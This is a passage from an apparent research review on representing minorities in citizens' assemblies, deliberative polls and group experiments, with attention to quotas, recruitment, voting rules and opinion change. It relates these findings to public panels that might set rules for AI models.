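Quotas on seven demographic traits did no better than a simple lottery at representing levels of climate concern. Adding a quota for party barely helped, even though party and climate concern were moderately related. An organiser who wants an opinion minority on the panel therefore has to ask people about that opinion directly. But few people may have formed an opinion yet on a new question, such as how an AI model should treat reclaimed slurs.

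Kalayci and colleagues also showed respondents pairs of imaginary panel members and asked which would represent them better. Party and climate concern mattered more on average than any demographic characteristic. This doesn't show that demographic quotas are unimportant, because an average over the British public mostly reflects people who are white and not disabled. In the task about a general-purpose assembly, women were 12 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate of a different gender, while men were 5 points less likely. The researchers didn't formally test that difference, but it may mean that people care more about sharing a characteristic when their own group has often been left out.

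### Extra letters, added seats and door-knocking

The most common remedy is to send more invitations to places where few people reply. Climate Assembly UK sent a fifth of its letters to addresses in the most deprived areas. The Sortition Foundation did the same for the democracy assembly, and the volunteers' neighbourhoods closely matched the national spread of poor and rich areas. Two-thirds of the Black volunteers lived in the most deprived 30% of areas, compared with one-third of all volunteers.

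Yet more than half of the volunteers from those areas had higher-level qualifications, compared with 27 per cent of adults in England and Wales. The extra letters had reached poor neighbourhoods, but mainly their better-educated residents had replied. Gill and Lord concluded that a quota based on neighbourhood deprivation can't replace one based on education, although the Foundation had sometimes used the two interchangeably.

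Other organisers change the number of seats. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia held an assembly on electoral reform, drawing one man and one woman from each of its 79 electoral districts. None of the 158 people chosen was Aboriginal, although Aboriginal people made up about 4 per cent of the province's population. If they had been as likely as anyone else to reach the final draw, the chance of selecting none would have been less than 1 per cent, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The organisers then added an Aboriginal man and an Aboriginal woman, but two seats out of 160 was only about a third of a proportional share, and the province has around 200 First Nations with different histories and interests.

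Climate Assembly UK chose 105 members to match the population and added five places for groups that were very small or likely to lose members. Northern Ireland, for example, got four seats instead of three. In Wrocław, Warsaw and Poznań, organisers allocated seats by the square root of each district's population, so a district with four times as many people got only twice as many seats. They then gave the smallest districts extra seats. This allocation helps minorities who live close together but not those scattered across a city.

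Recruiters can also go to people's homes. For the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018, the market research firm RED C sent interviewers to randomly chosen areas, where they called at every nth house and picked someone in the household at random. Gill and Lord proposed sending letters to the general public and knocking on doors to reach groups that the letters miss, such as people from ethnic minorities with few qualifications. They had begun to look into this but had no results to report.

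People who agree on the doorstep to take part don't always attend. The Irish Citizens' Assembly had 99 seats for citizens and replaced 53 members in little more than a year, according to its *Selection of members*. Twenty of the 53 had never come to a meeting. Most of those who withdrew gave personal reasons, including illness, a relative's illness or a change of job.

Payment and practical help should make it easier for people to accept an invitation and to stay. British Columbia paid its members 150 Canadian dollars for each meeting day. Organisers normally offer the same terms to everyone they invite, so we can't tell from recruitment records how many people would have refused without the money. A stronger argument for support is that drop-out rates differed between groups in the 25 assemblies that Assos and colleagues examined.

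Recruitment rules can exclude minorities too. The Irish assembly turned away anyone who had campaigned, was campaigning or intended to campaign for an interest group on any of its topics. Like the lottery itself, this rule kept organised groups from taking over, but it also meant that members of small affected communities who had campaigned about their own problems could send in submissions but not join.

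### Recruiting people who belong to several groups

EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded research project, is trying to design assemblies around intersectional groups from the start. *EU-CIEMBLY Project* (Lopes, 2026) describes three pilots planned for 2026, all on housing. The first, in Colchester, England, let affected communities help design the assembly and set its agenda. The second, in Cyprus, tested different recruitment and content meant to reflect the experience of people in several marginalised groups. The third, planned as an online assembly across Europe in November, was to bring together people deeply affected by housing insecurity to deliberate among themselves. Members of a separate group like this are no longer outnumbered, but they still have to persuade whoever makes the decision.

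*Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026), from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, summarises eight recommendations that the project published in September. The main one is to address intersectionality continuously instead of treating it as a formality during recruitment. Organisers would provide childcare, transport and digital training, and check throughout whether members can still take part fully. The other recommendations include common European standards for inclusion, changes to the EU's own citizens' panels, long-term funding for organisations that work with intersectional groups, and ways to make sure that an assembly's proposals reach the policymakers responsible.

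These measures address gaps in the British records, but there is less evidence that they work. The project issued its advice before the last pilot was due to run, and because the three assemblies differ in place, recruitment and format, researchers can't tell which change made a difference. The recommendations also don't settle how many seats an intersectional group should have.

### More than a proportional share

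Some political philosophers think that small disadvantaged groups should have more seats than their share of the population would give them. The article in The Conversation makes this case for homeless people, the very poor, people with little education and those with chronic illnesses, who find it harder to take part and to be treated as equals. On this view, a panel needs enough members of such a group for the other panelists to take the group's opinions and internal differences seriously, even if the panel then looks less like the population.

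The main objection to giving a small group extra seats is that a lottery is supposed to give everyone an equal chance. Suppose a panel of 100 represents 50 million adults, so each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of a seat. If a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population gets five seats instead of one, its members' chances rise to 1 in 100,000. Everyone else's fall to about 1 in 521,000, a very small loss for each person. Chances are already unequal. In about a third of the European assemblies with enough information to judge, organisers used a method for the final draw that gave them no control over each volunteer's chance of selection.

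The objection has more force when the assembly votes. Four additional votes could decide a close question, and people outside the group could fairly ask why it got them. Survey researchers who interview extra members of a small group give each answer less weight afterwards, but an assembly could hardly give five of its members a fifth of a vote each. Someone must also decide which groups deserve extra seats, and a commissioner could favour groups likely to agree with it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued against over-representing minorities because it could make a panel's judgement less reliable.

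The case for giving minority groups extra seats so that they are present and heard seems stronger than the objection, at least where a group's proportional share is only one or two seats. The case is weaker where the panel decides by a bare majority. Organisers would do well to choose which groups get extra seats, and publish their reasons, before recruitment starts.

### The Irish recruitment breach

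In January 2018 the Irish assembly met to discuss how the country should hold referendums. Thirteen new members had joined over the winter to replace people who had left. A random check by the assembly's staff then found that one RED C recruiter had broken the rules. The recruiter had telephoned seven people found through friends and family instead of going door to door, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Statement from the Citizens Assembly* (2018).

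The assembly barred all seven from its remaining work. They had attended only that weekend, but they had voted. The chair, Mary Laffoy, decided that nobody could now determine the majority view on four of the questions. Two of those had passed with 51 and 52 per cent. RED C carried out an audit and called the breach an isolated incident.

RED C still had to fill its demographic quotas when it replaced members, but the quotas didn't protect against this kind of breach because a recruiter's acquaintances can match a required age, gender and social class as well as strangers can. Detecting it required checking how the recruiter had found people, and that check came only after those people had voted.

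The Pro Life Campaign, which opposes abortion, demanded a full audit of the assembly's recruitment (Irish Examiner, *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process*, 2018). The assembly had voted on abortion the year before, when none of the seven was a member, and said the breach had no effect on that work. But people on the losing side of a vote have a particular interest in knowing how the organisers chose the voters. The assembly published RED C's audit in full, along with the rules the recruiter had broken.

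### Whether the public minds who is missing

If the public rejected the results of unrepresentative panels, commissioners would have a reason to recruit more carefully. Researchers tested for this reaction in Luxembourg while the climate assembly was still meeting. They randomly divided 2,250 residents into seven groups of about 300. One group learned only that the assembly existed and how it worked. The other six groups also each read one true comparison between the assembly's members and the population, for example on education or satisfaction with the government. Everyone then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one.

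None of the comparisons made a statistically significant difference. The group without extra information gave an average of 6.2. The highest average was 6.3, among people who read that nationals and non-nationals had their proper shares.

The researchers then split respondents by their opinion of the assembly a few months earlier. Among those who had been sceptical or neutral, reading about the fair balance of nationalities raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4. Among those who had been favourable, acceptance fell when they learned that less-educated people were under-represented, or that government supporters or people with pro-climate views were over-represented. These results are plausible but fragile. The researchers made dozens of such comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance. Also, only one of the six facts described a fair balance.

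People did not react more strongly when the information concerned their own group. Less-educated respondents who learned that people like them were under-represented were no less willing to accept the results. Highly educated respondents who read the same fact lowered their rating by almost a point, although this comparison involved only about 75 people on each side.

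## Deliberative polls: how opinions move when minorities are in the discussion

Deliberative polls record what participants think before and after they talk. Researchers need both records to find out whether a minority had any influence, because a membership list shows only whether it was present. Organisers also assign participants to small groups at random, so researchers can compare groups whose membership differs only by chance.

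### Three ways a group can move

Critics of group discussion have long worried that people conform to one another's views, that groups become more extreme, and that disadvantaged members adopt the views of advantaged ones. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked for all three effects in 21 deliberative polls, most of them British or American. The data cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and 139 policy questions. Each of the 2,601 observations is one group's change on one question.

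The researchers put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the neutral point. For each pair they took the group's average before and after discussion, A₁ and A₂, and its standard deviation before and after, s₁ and s₂, which measures how spread out the answers are. They then defined:

- Homogenization: H = s₁ − s₂. It is positive when the members' answers move closer together.
- Polarization: P = (A₂ − A₁) × S, where S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. It is positive when the average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. (This differs from the everyday sense of two camps drifting apart.)
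- Domination: D = (A₂ − A₁) × R, where R is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. It is positive when the group moves towards the view that its advantaged members held at the start.

Participants counted as "advantaged" if they were men, had more education than the median participant in that poll, or had a higher income than the median. The researchers also looked at people with all three advantages.

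Suppose eight people discuss whether an AI model should remove every post that contains a certain slur. Each person's view is a number from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Two of them, Gus and Hal, are Black and use the word among friends. The other six are white.

| Member | Gender | Education | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Woman | Higher | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Beth | Woman | Higher | 0.8 | 0.8 |
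| Carl | Man | Higher | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dina | Woman | Higher | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Evan | Man | Lower | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Faye | Woman | Lower | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Gus | Man | Lower | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hal | Man | Lower | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Group average | | | 0.600 | 0.675 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.255 | 0.109 |

Homogenization is 0.255 − 0.109 = 0.146. The group started above 0.5 and its average rose, so polarization is 0.075. The better-educated members started at 0.8, above the group's average, so the same rise also counts as domination by education, with a value of 0.075. The men started at 0.425, below the group's average, so domination by gender is −0.075, which Luskin and colleagues call opposition.

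None of these figures shows which members moved toward the others' views. The white members averaged 0.73 both before and after the discussion, so the whole rise in the group's average came from Gus and Hal. Calculating D by ethnicity would have revealed a problem, but the study did not do this for its 21 polls.

### What happened in the 21 polls

| Measure | Average | Share of pairs in which it was positive |
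|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

These effects are tiny. The spread of opinion in the invented group fell about 11 times as much as it did in the average real group. Yet the participants did change their minds, with answers moving by an average of 0.2 in either direction, a little less than one step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The polarization figure is mildly encouraging for opinion minorities, because a group that moves towards the middle usually moves towards the side with less support.

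On each single measure of advantage, both sides moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly more. For example, less-educated members moved 0.023 towards the better educated, who moved 0.057 towards them. But people with all three advantages, who made up just under a fifth of participants, moved less than everyone else. They moved 0.031 towards the others, who moved 0.066 towards them. This is hard to reconcile with the −0.015 in the table. If four-fifths of a group moved 0.066 in one direction and the rest moved 0.031 in the other, the group's average would shift by about 0.047 towards the advantaged. Differences between groups could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. This comparison is therefore the least certain of the four, although it is the closest to a small elite facing everyone else.

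Luskin and colleagues interpret the near-zero averages as a sign that people were weighing arguments. They reason that social pressure would push all three measures well above zero, whereas good arguments should move groups in either direction about equally often. This is plausible, but pressure and argument could also have cancelled each other out. Ideally, the researchers would compare the results with the opinions people would hold if they had unlimited time and information, but nobody can observe those opinions.

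They also partly credit the format. Participants make no joint decision, organisers discourage shows of hands and early statements of final positions, and random assignment mixes the groups. Other formats sometimes produce strong versions of all three effects, and there is little systematic evidence on which features prevent them. An assembly that votes on rules for an AI model might keep the random mixing, but it has to make a joint decision.

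### What the measures miss

The study doesn't cover ethnicity, religion, disability or citizenship. On each measure it used, about half of the participants were disadvantaged, so most of them were not heavily outnumbered. A linear estimate of what would happen if only a fifth of a group were disadvantaged gave averages between −0.014 and 0.012. But that estimate may not apply to a group's only Roma or deaf member, whose situation is quite different from being one of a few women.

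When a minority is small, the formula can also show a group moving away from the majority's starting point even though the minority moved further. Suppose two of ten members start at 0.2, the other eight start at 0.8, and everyone ends at 0.6. The two have moved twice as far as the eight, but the group's average has fallen from 0.68 to 0.60. If the eight are the advantaged members, D is −0.08 and the case counts as opposition. Luskin and colleagues discuss this property and defend their choice on the grounds that they wanted to know where the whole group ended up. That is reasonable for judging deliberation in general, but someone worried about a minority would want to know how far each side moved.

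Opinion data also can't show who spoke. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, report that many participants in two online deliberative polls hardly spoke. Women and less-educated people spoke less than men and highly educated people. The political scientist Alice Siu found that these gaps disappeared after adjusting for background characteristics and how much people already knew. It's unclear how reassuring this is, because people who speak less because they know fewer facts about policy are still speaking less, and someone with direct experience of a problem may do badly on a quiz about it. O'Flynn and Sood also worry that a minority may have too few members in some groups to speak up, since random assignment spreads them unevenly. Speaking time is also limited, since five hours of discussion among 20 people would give each person 15 minutes if the moderator never spoke, and O'Flynn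 and Sood put the real figure at about ten.

Some of the researchers behind the 21-poll study have an interest in its result. Fishkin holds the trade mark on his method, and the fees from it support research, according to *Deliberative Poll® Supports Integration of the Roma in Bulgarian Society*, the organisers' summary of a 2007 poll on which he and Luskin both advised. Sood, however, also co-wrote the critical assessment with O'Flynn. The researchers have published their data, so a sceptic could repeat the analysis and add ethnicity wherever the original surveys asked about it.

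### How participants rated the experience

*Discussion Group Composition and Deliberation Experience* (2017) used 27 deliberative polls from 2004 to examine how participants' opinion of the event was related to their sex, age, race and education, and to the make-up of their randomly assigned groups. Women, young people, non-white people and those without a degree generally rated the event positively. The paper found no evidence that they rated it more highly when their group contained more people like them.

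This counts against one argument for seating members of a minority together, that they will feel more comfortable. It doesn't settle the question, because random assignment produces few groups in which a small minority is numerous, and those groups would be the best test. A good rating is also weak evidence of influence, since people can enjoy a respectful discussion even if nobody adopts their view. In the Bulgarian poll, 72 per cent of participants gave the event ten out of ten, though it is very unlikely that all of them got the outcome they wanted.

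J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* summarises three evaluations from 2004 and 2005 that looked at opinions instead of ratings. They covered 3,128 Americans in 330 discussion groups. The researchers found little evidence that a group's ideological or demographic make-up affected its members' opinions afterwards. The participants were somewhat whiter than the American population and much more likely to have a degree.

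This result offers some comfort to members of a minority who fear being swayed by a hostile discussion group. But if it makes little difference who is in the group, seating more members of a minority may not change anyone else's mind either. Their presence would then matter mainly for other reasons, such as the questions a discussion group sends to the experts, or the trust of people who see someone like themselves taking part. The result fits poorly with a central argument for presence, which is that people with direct experience bring arguments nobody else would make. One possible explanation is that the briefing material had already covered the main arguments on these topics. A question with a less familiar minority viewpoint would be a harder test of the result.

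### When the minority is the subject

In April 2007, 255 Bulgarians spent a weekend discussing housing, crime and education policy towards the Roma, a poor and often segregated minority. The Centre for Liberal Strategies, a Bulgarian policy institute, organised the event with a polling firm and other partners. Roma made up 10 per cent of the participants, compared with 6 per cent of the 1,344 people who answered the first questionnaire. The next table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

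| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods | 43 | 21 |
| The government should hire more Roma police officers | 32 | 56 |
| The government should hire more Roma in the courts | 26 | 45 |
| Roma schools should close and buses should take the children to other schools | 42 | 66 |
| More frequent police checks only on Roma would be unfair | 29 | 34 |
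| The government should legalise buildings that meet the regulations and destroy the rest | 66 | 77 |
| Power should be cut off in neighbourhoods where residents do not pay | 82 | 75 |
| Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease that affect everyone | 60 | 69 |

Support for separate neighbourhoods fell by 22 points, or about 56 people. Only about 25 participants were Roma, so at least 30 of those who changed their minds must have been other Bulgarians. The organisers' summary compares attendees with non-attendees only on their characteristics and knowledge before the event, so it can't rule out a wider change in public opinion. However, news alone is unlikely to have moved people this far in a short time.

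It is less certain whether the Roma would have been better protected. If the participants had been an assembly deciding by bare majority, they would have voted to hire more Roma police officers but not more Roma court staff, and to cut off power to whole neighbourhoods, including any residents who had paid their bills. Only about a third agreed that singling out Roma for more police checks would be unfair, so a ban on the practice might well have failed. Support also rose for destroying buildings that broke the regulations, which could have left some Roma families homeless. But support for the government helping residents of illegal housing get loans to build new homes rose too, from 47 to 55 per cent.

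Under an 80 per cent threshold, none of the measures in the table that favoured the Roma would have passed, but the power cuts would also have failed. Support for the cuts fell from 82 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it, so the threshold would have protected the Roma from them only after deliberation.

The summary counts support for integration as a gain without reporting what the Roma participants wanted. The share of all participants who thought the Roma favoured keeping separate Roma schools fell from 62 per cent before the discussion to 48 per cent afterwards, but neither figure measures what Roma parents preferred. Even if the organisers had published separate answers for the 25 or so Roma participants, the margin of error would have been about 20 points either way.

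Organisers can invite extra members of a small minority so that more discussion groups include one. Australia held a deliberative poll with 400 participants on reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people in February 2001. Indigenous Australians made up only about 2 per cent of the population, so a plain lottery would have seated about eight of them, too few for most small groups to have one. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation, the organisers deliberately over-represented them. Since a poll takes no vote, researchers could report the minority's answers separately and still weight the national total correctly.

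Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling® on Reconciliation in Australia* reports that attitudes towards Aboriginal people and reconciliation policies shifted, but does not say how far. In *Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts* (2018), Kim, Fishkin and Luskin concluded from two deliberative polls that structured discussion between groups can improve relations between them. Better relations are valuable, but a non-Indigenous participant could still oppose Indigenous Australians' claims about land, compensation and political rights, even after a friendly weekend of discussion.

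A rule meant to focus a poll on the people most affected by a decision can exclude some of them. In a 2007 poll on schooling in Northern Ireland, where most Catholic and Protestant children attend separate schools, only parents of school-age children could take part, which left out the pupils. O'Flynn and Sood point out that it also left out people who planned to have children, and older parents whose experience might have suggested other ways to see the problem. Men were under-represented, apparently because the recruiters had too little time to reach those who were out at work.

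America in One Room had a more serious gap of this kind. In 2019 more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, including immigration. Registered voters are citizens, so the sample left out the immigrants with the most to lose from immigration policy. Naturalized citizens and citizens with immigrant relatives could speak from experience, but nobody in the room should have been at risk of deportation. Fishkin, Siu and two colleagues published a 2021 analysis presenting such events as a possible remedy for extreme partisan polarization. Gaines, in *Partisan Polarization Is Alive and Well, but Is It Insurmountable?*, thought the benefits of deliberative polls far outweighed the risks, but the worst risk Gaines saw was that people might argue.

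The event had a control group, which makes it easier to attribute changes of opinion to the weekend. But it focused mainly on the distance between Democrats and Republicans. If the two parties move closer together on deportation, the new common position may be better or worse for immigrants than the old average. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people, adds that the evidence of reduced polarization concerns complex policy questions, not symbolic issues tied closely to identity. Many disputes about minorities have elements of both. A rule on reclaimed slurs, for example, involves error rates and moderation costs as well as strong feelings about who may use a word.

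### Whether people change places

An average can stay the same while many individuals change their minds. If ten supporters of a proposal become opponents and ten opponents become supporters, the minority is as large as before but has different members. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this opinion mixing. They measure it by taking every possible pair of participants and checking whether the one who was more favourable before the discussion was still more favourable afterwards. The result is Kendall's τ:

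τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means that nobody changed places, even if the whole group moved in one direction. Lower values mean more mixing.

They applied the measure to two online polls that Meta held with Stanford in 2022 and 2023. The second poll was about generative AI. Each poll had a control group that answered both questionnaires but was not briefed and did not join the discussions.

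| | 2022 poll | 2023 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| Control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Questions | 71 | 44 |
| Median τ, deliberators | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median τ, control group | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions with more mixing among deliberators | 69 | 41 |

The difference between the groups is very consistent but small. On the median question in 2022, about 62 per cent of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65 per cent in the control group. Much of the reordering happens because people don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice.

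Opinions in the control groups converged slightly on almost every question, though nobody had discussed anything, so some of the mild homogenization that Luskin and colleagues found in the 21-poll study may come from answering the same questionnaire again. People who deliberated in 2022 became more divided on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with two in the control group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discussion always reduces dissent.

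Mixing is a good sign for an opinion minority because it suggests that people are not stuck on one side. It helps an affected minority much less, because the policy still burdens the same people even though the people who hold a view may change. Goyal and colleagues deliberately left out questions about demographics and identity, so their results can't show whether members of ethnic or religious minorities moved more than others.

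A third poll, held in 2021, had 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. To study how opinions moved, the researchers used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from the discussions for whether they supported the proposal, gave examples or anecdotes, or added something new. The model scored support from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support). When a group's average support score was one point higher, its opinion moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale of 0 to 10. Even people who had said nothing on the topic moved by 1.2 points.

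The link was stronger in groups that gave more examples and anecdotes, while new information made no detectable difference. This offers some support for Young's case for storytelling, because a personal story would score well on this measure. It is less encouraging for minorities who mainly contribute facts that nobody else in the group knows. But the result is only a correlation, and people who had already changed their minds after reading the briefing would speak differently. The support score also averaged statements rather than people, so a majority that talked more would count for more.

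### From opinions to decisions

Participants probably find it easier to change their minds when they have no vote to win, but whoever reads the results then decides what to do with them. Some of those who commission polls act on the results. Texas regulators convened several polls on energy, which contributed to large investments in wind power. After the Roma poll, Bulgaria's prime minister praised the method as a way "to get public support for other crucial or divisive issues", but the organisers' summary records no promise to adopt any of the proposals. A government could have cited the 66 per cent who wanted to close Roma schools and ignored the 56 per cent who wanted more Roma police officers.

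Most of the public also never takes part. Bulgarian television broadcast the Roma discussions, but watching a debate is very different from spending a weekend with Roma participants, and the people who employ, teach and police the Roma would mostly have kept their earlier opinions. A company that writes rules for an AI model, however, can act on a panel's advice without first persuading the public.

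If it wanted to know how a default would affect a particular minority, it would need about 100 of that group's members to estimate their opinion to within ten percentage points. It could publish their answers separately and commit in advance to explaining any decision that went against them.

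## Experiments and court juries: group make-up and voting rules

Some experiments can show how a minority fares when a group has to vote. Deliberative polls don't test this because they end without a joint decision. In the experiments, researchers assemble groups with a chosen mix of people, assign different voting rules to different groups, and compare the results. Most of these groups have three to ten members, so they resemble one discussion table more than a whole panel.

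### Women in five-person groups

For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) assigned 470 students and local residents to 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Before each session, the researchers rolled dice to choose whether the group would decide by majority or unanimously.

Participants knew that they would later earn money at a task and that the group's decision would determine how they shared it. They could let everyone keep their own earnings, guarantee a minimum income or split the money equally. Their instructions were to choose the most just principle, for society at large as well as for themselves. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and then voted by secret ballot.

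The researchers recorded each person separately and measured who spoke for how long. An equal share would be 20 per cent each.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

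Under majority rule, a woman alone with four men spoke 40 per cent less than the average man in her group. Requiring unanimity closed most of that gap, and the remaining difference in groups with one or two women was not statistically significant.

Karpowitz and colleagues explain this by what each rule leads people to expect. If a decision needs every vote, members expect to hear from everyone. If it needs three votes out of five, three people who agree can ignore the other two. But unanimity encourages anyone who is outnumbered, including men. The average woman's share under unanimity stayed between 17 and 18 per cent in every mix, while the men spoke more as their number fell, and a man alone with four women took 29 per cent of the conversation. In the researchers' regression, unanimity changes the gap between men's and women's shares by

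−0.174 + 0.069 × (number of women)

This is negative in groups with one or two women and positive in groups with three or four. The raw averages do not fully match this pattern, since the gap in groups with three women was slightly smaller under unanimity.

After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. The next table shows how often a woman received the most votes. For comparison, the last column shows roughly what percentage to expect if gender made no difference and there were no ties.

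| | Majority rule | Unanimity | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women outnumbered | 13% | 25% | about 28% |
| Women in the majority | 73% | 53% | about 70% |

No woman who was alone in a majority-rule group ranked first for influence. The researchers estimate that speaking time accounts for 59 per cent of the combined effect of voting rule and gender mix on influence. Interruptions also seem to matter. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when a majority-rule group had few women, those women received more unfriendly interruptions than friendly ones, and then lost influence in their own eyes and in others'. Related research found that groups in which women had more authority chose more generous help for the poor, so women's say in the discussion may also affect the group's decision.

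The experiment had only six to ten groups for each combination of voting rule and gender mix, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the expected direction to count as significant. They recruited only white, non-Hispanic people, because testing the effects of race as well would have taken many more groups. We can therefore only guess whether unanimity would do as much for the only Black or deaf person at a table.

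### Who else sits at the table

Large public meetings offer a test with more people in more ordinary conditions. In 2007, the American non-profit AmericaSpeaks held a meeting on health care in California, with more than 2,000 people at tables of about ten. The organisers assigned people to tables as they arrived, which left each table's political mix largely to chance. Participants were most satisfied at tables with moderate political differences, and less satisfied where everybody agreed or views were very far apart. However, few people at any kind of table said they were dissatisfied.

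In 2010 the same organisation held a meeting on the federal budget in 19 cities at once. Researchers surveyed 2,793 participants at 339 randomly assigned tables before and after the discussion. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all shifted to the right at more conservative tables and to the left at more liberal ones. Conservatives at conservative tables did not become especially extreme.

This is in tension with the three evaluations that J-PAL summarises, which found that a group's make-up had little effect on opinions. The budget study estimated each person's general political position from several questions, which reduces the noise in single answers and may have helped it detect smaller shifts. If its result is right, an outnumbered member is in a weak position, because a lone dissenter at a table of ten hears nine people who disagree, while each of the others hears only one.

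Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) report a more reassuring result in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*. They randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two United States senators to discuss immigration online, to work through the same material alone with guidance, or only to receive the information. Discussion had almost twice the effect of guided reflection on a combined set of measures, including satisfaction and knowledge. They found little evidence that it did less for women, non-white participants or people with less education. But these benefits, like participants' ratings of deliberative polls, are weak evidence of influence.

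### Decisions about people who are absent

For many questions about AI models, the people most affected won't be on the panel. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, studied a small version of this problem. Each of 216 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, Germany, received ten points worth 50 cents each and decided how many to keep. The rest went to a local organisation that helps refugees, none of whom took part in the discussions.

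Participants first decided alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three, some made up of people with similar first choices and others of people with different ones. Each group chatted anonymously by text for up to 15 minutes, then voted on how much each member would keep. In some groups, the vote had to be unanimous or nobody received anything. In the others, the middle of the three votes decided the outcome. Everyone then decided alone once more.

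The table shows the average number of points, out of ten, that went to the refugee organisation. "Selfish" members had kept more than six points at first and "generous" members fewer than six.

| Group | Alone, before | Group vote | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three generous members | 7.06 | 6.58 | 7.14 |
| Three selfish members | 0.96 | 2.81 | 1.42 |
| Mixed | 3.84 | 4.49 | 3.92 |

Selfish people became more generous when they had to justify themselves to others, even to others who were just as selfish. In mixed groups, they went from giving 1.19 points to voting to give 3.48. Generous members dropped much less, from 6.84 to 6.14. Jachimowicz and Puppe also report that selfish members strongly influenced mixed groups that had no generous member, but a single generous member was enough to cancel this influence. One sympathetic person may therefore help an absent minority.

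The voting rule mattered less. Groups gave 4.7 points under unanimity and 4.3 under the median rule, a difference that could easily be chance, and 29 of the 37 median-rule groups voted unanimously anyway. The exception was groups of three selfish people, which gave 3.2 points under unanimity and 2.4 under the median rule. But that comparison includes 16 groups, and the statistical test treated their 48 members' votes as independent. The rule may matter more in larger groups. In a follow-up with groups of five, described in Jachimowicz (2025), *Essays on Deliberation and Voting in Small-Groups*, unanimity led members of mixed groups to exchange more messages.

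Most of the extra generosity disappeared as soon as people decided alone again. The researchers conclude that the groups were following a norm of fairness and that persuasion did not cause the change. A panel votes only once, so a temporary change could be enough to pass a recommendation. It would help less if the members later had to defend the recommendation to a sceptical public.

Biermann, Hüning and Mechtenberg (2021) found something similar in *How to talk about an out-group*. They asked pairs of pupils in 13 schools how much of a shared fund to give to refugee children. Pupils who chatted with their partner wrote about refugees in friendlier terms than pupils who wrote down their reasons alone, which the researchers attribute to a norm of political correctness. Friendly words in a discussion are therefore an unreliable guide to what people think, and possibly to how they will vote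 in secret.

Both studies asked people to give small sums to a sympathetic cause. A rule about an AI model can require more of them, such as putting up with more abuse on a platform so that strangers can keep their posts. Nobody had to explain why money would be useful to the refugees in Karlsruhe, but even well-meaning panel members would need someone to explain why a filter harms users who have reclaimed a slur.

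### Meeting separately first

If members of a disadvantaged group speak less in mixed groups, an organiser could let them meet by themselves before they join the others. Political scientists call discussion among similar people enclave deliberation. The term comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it mainly to warn about the practice. He argued that people in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for what they already believe, doubters keep quiet, and the group polarises.

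In a 2009 article, Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond gave "two cheers" for enclaves, arguing that disadvantaged people who first talk among themselves can work out what they want and practise saying it. They studied a civic forum in California on public broadband, whose members came from disadvantaged groups. The members became better informed and more confident, considered a range of views, and persuaded outsiders to take their conclusions seriously. A single forum with no comparison group is weak evidence, but it shows that such groups can avoid groupthink.

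The five-person experiment supports part of this argument. Women talked for longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they outnumbered men, but men did not talk for longer when their group was all male.

*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) reports a direct test of Sunstein's worry, carried out in Finland in 2012. The researchers sent 14 questions about immigration to 12,000 adults around the city of Turku and invited only people who clearly favoured or opposed immigration. Of those invited, 207 came, and the researchers randomly assigned them to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four people from each side. The groups usually had eight members, a moderator and written rules about showing respect and giving reasons.

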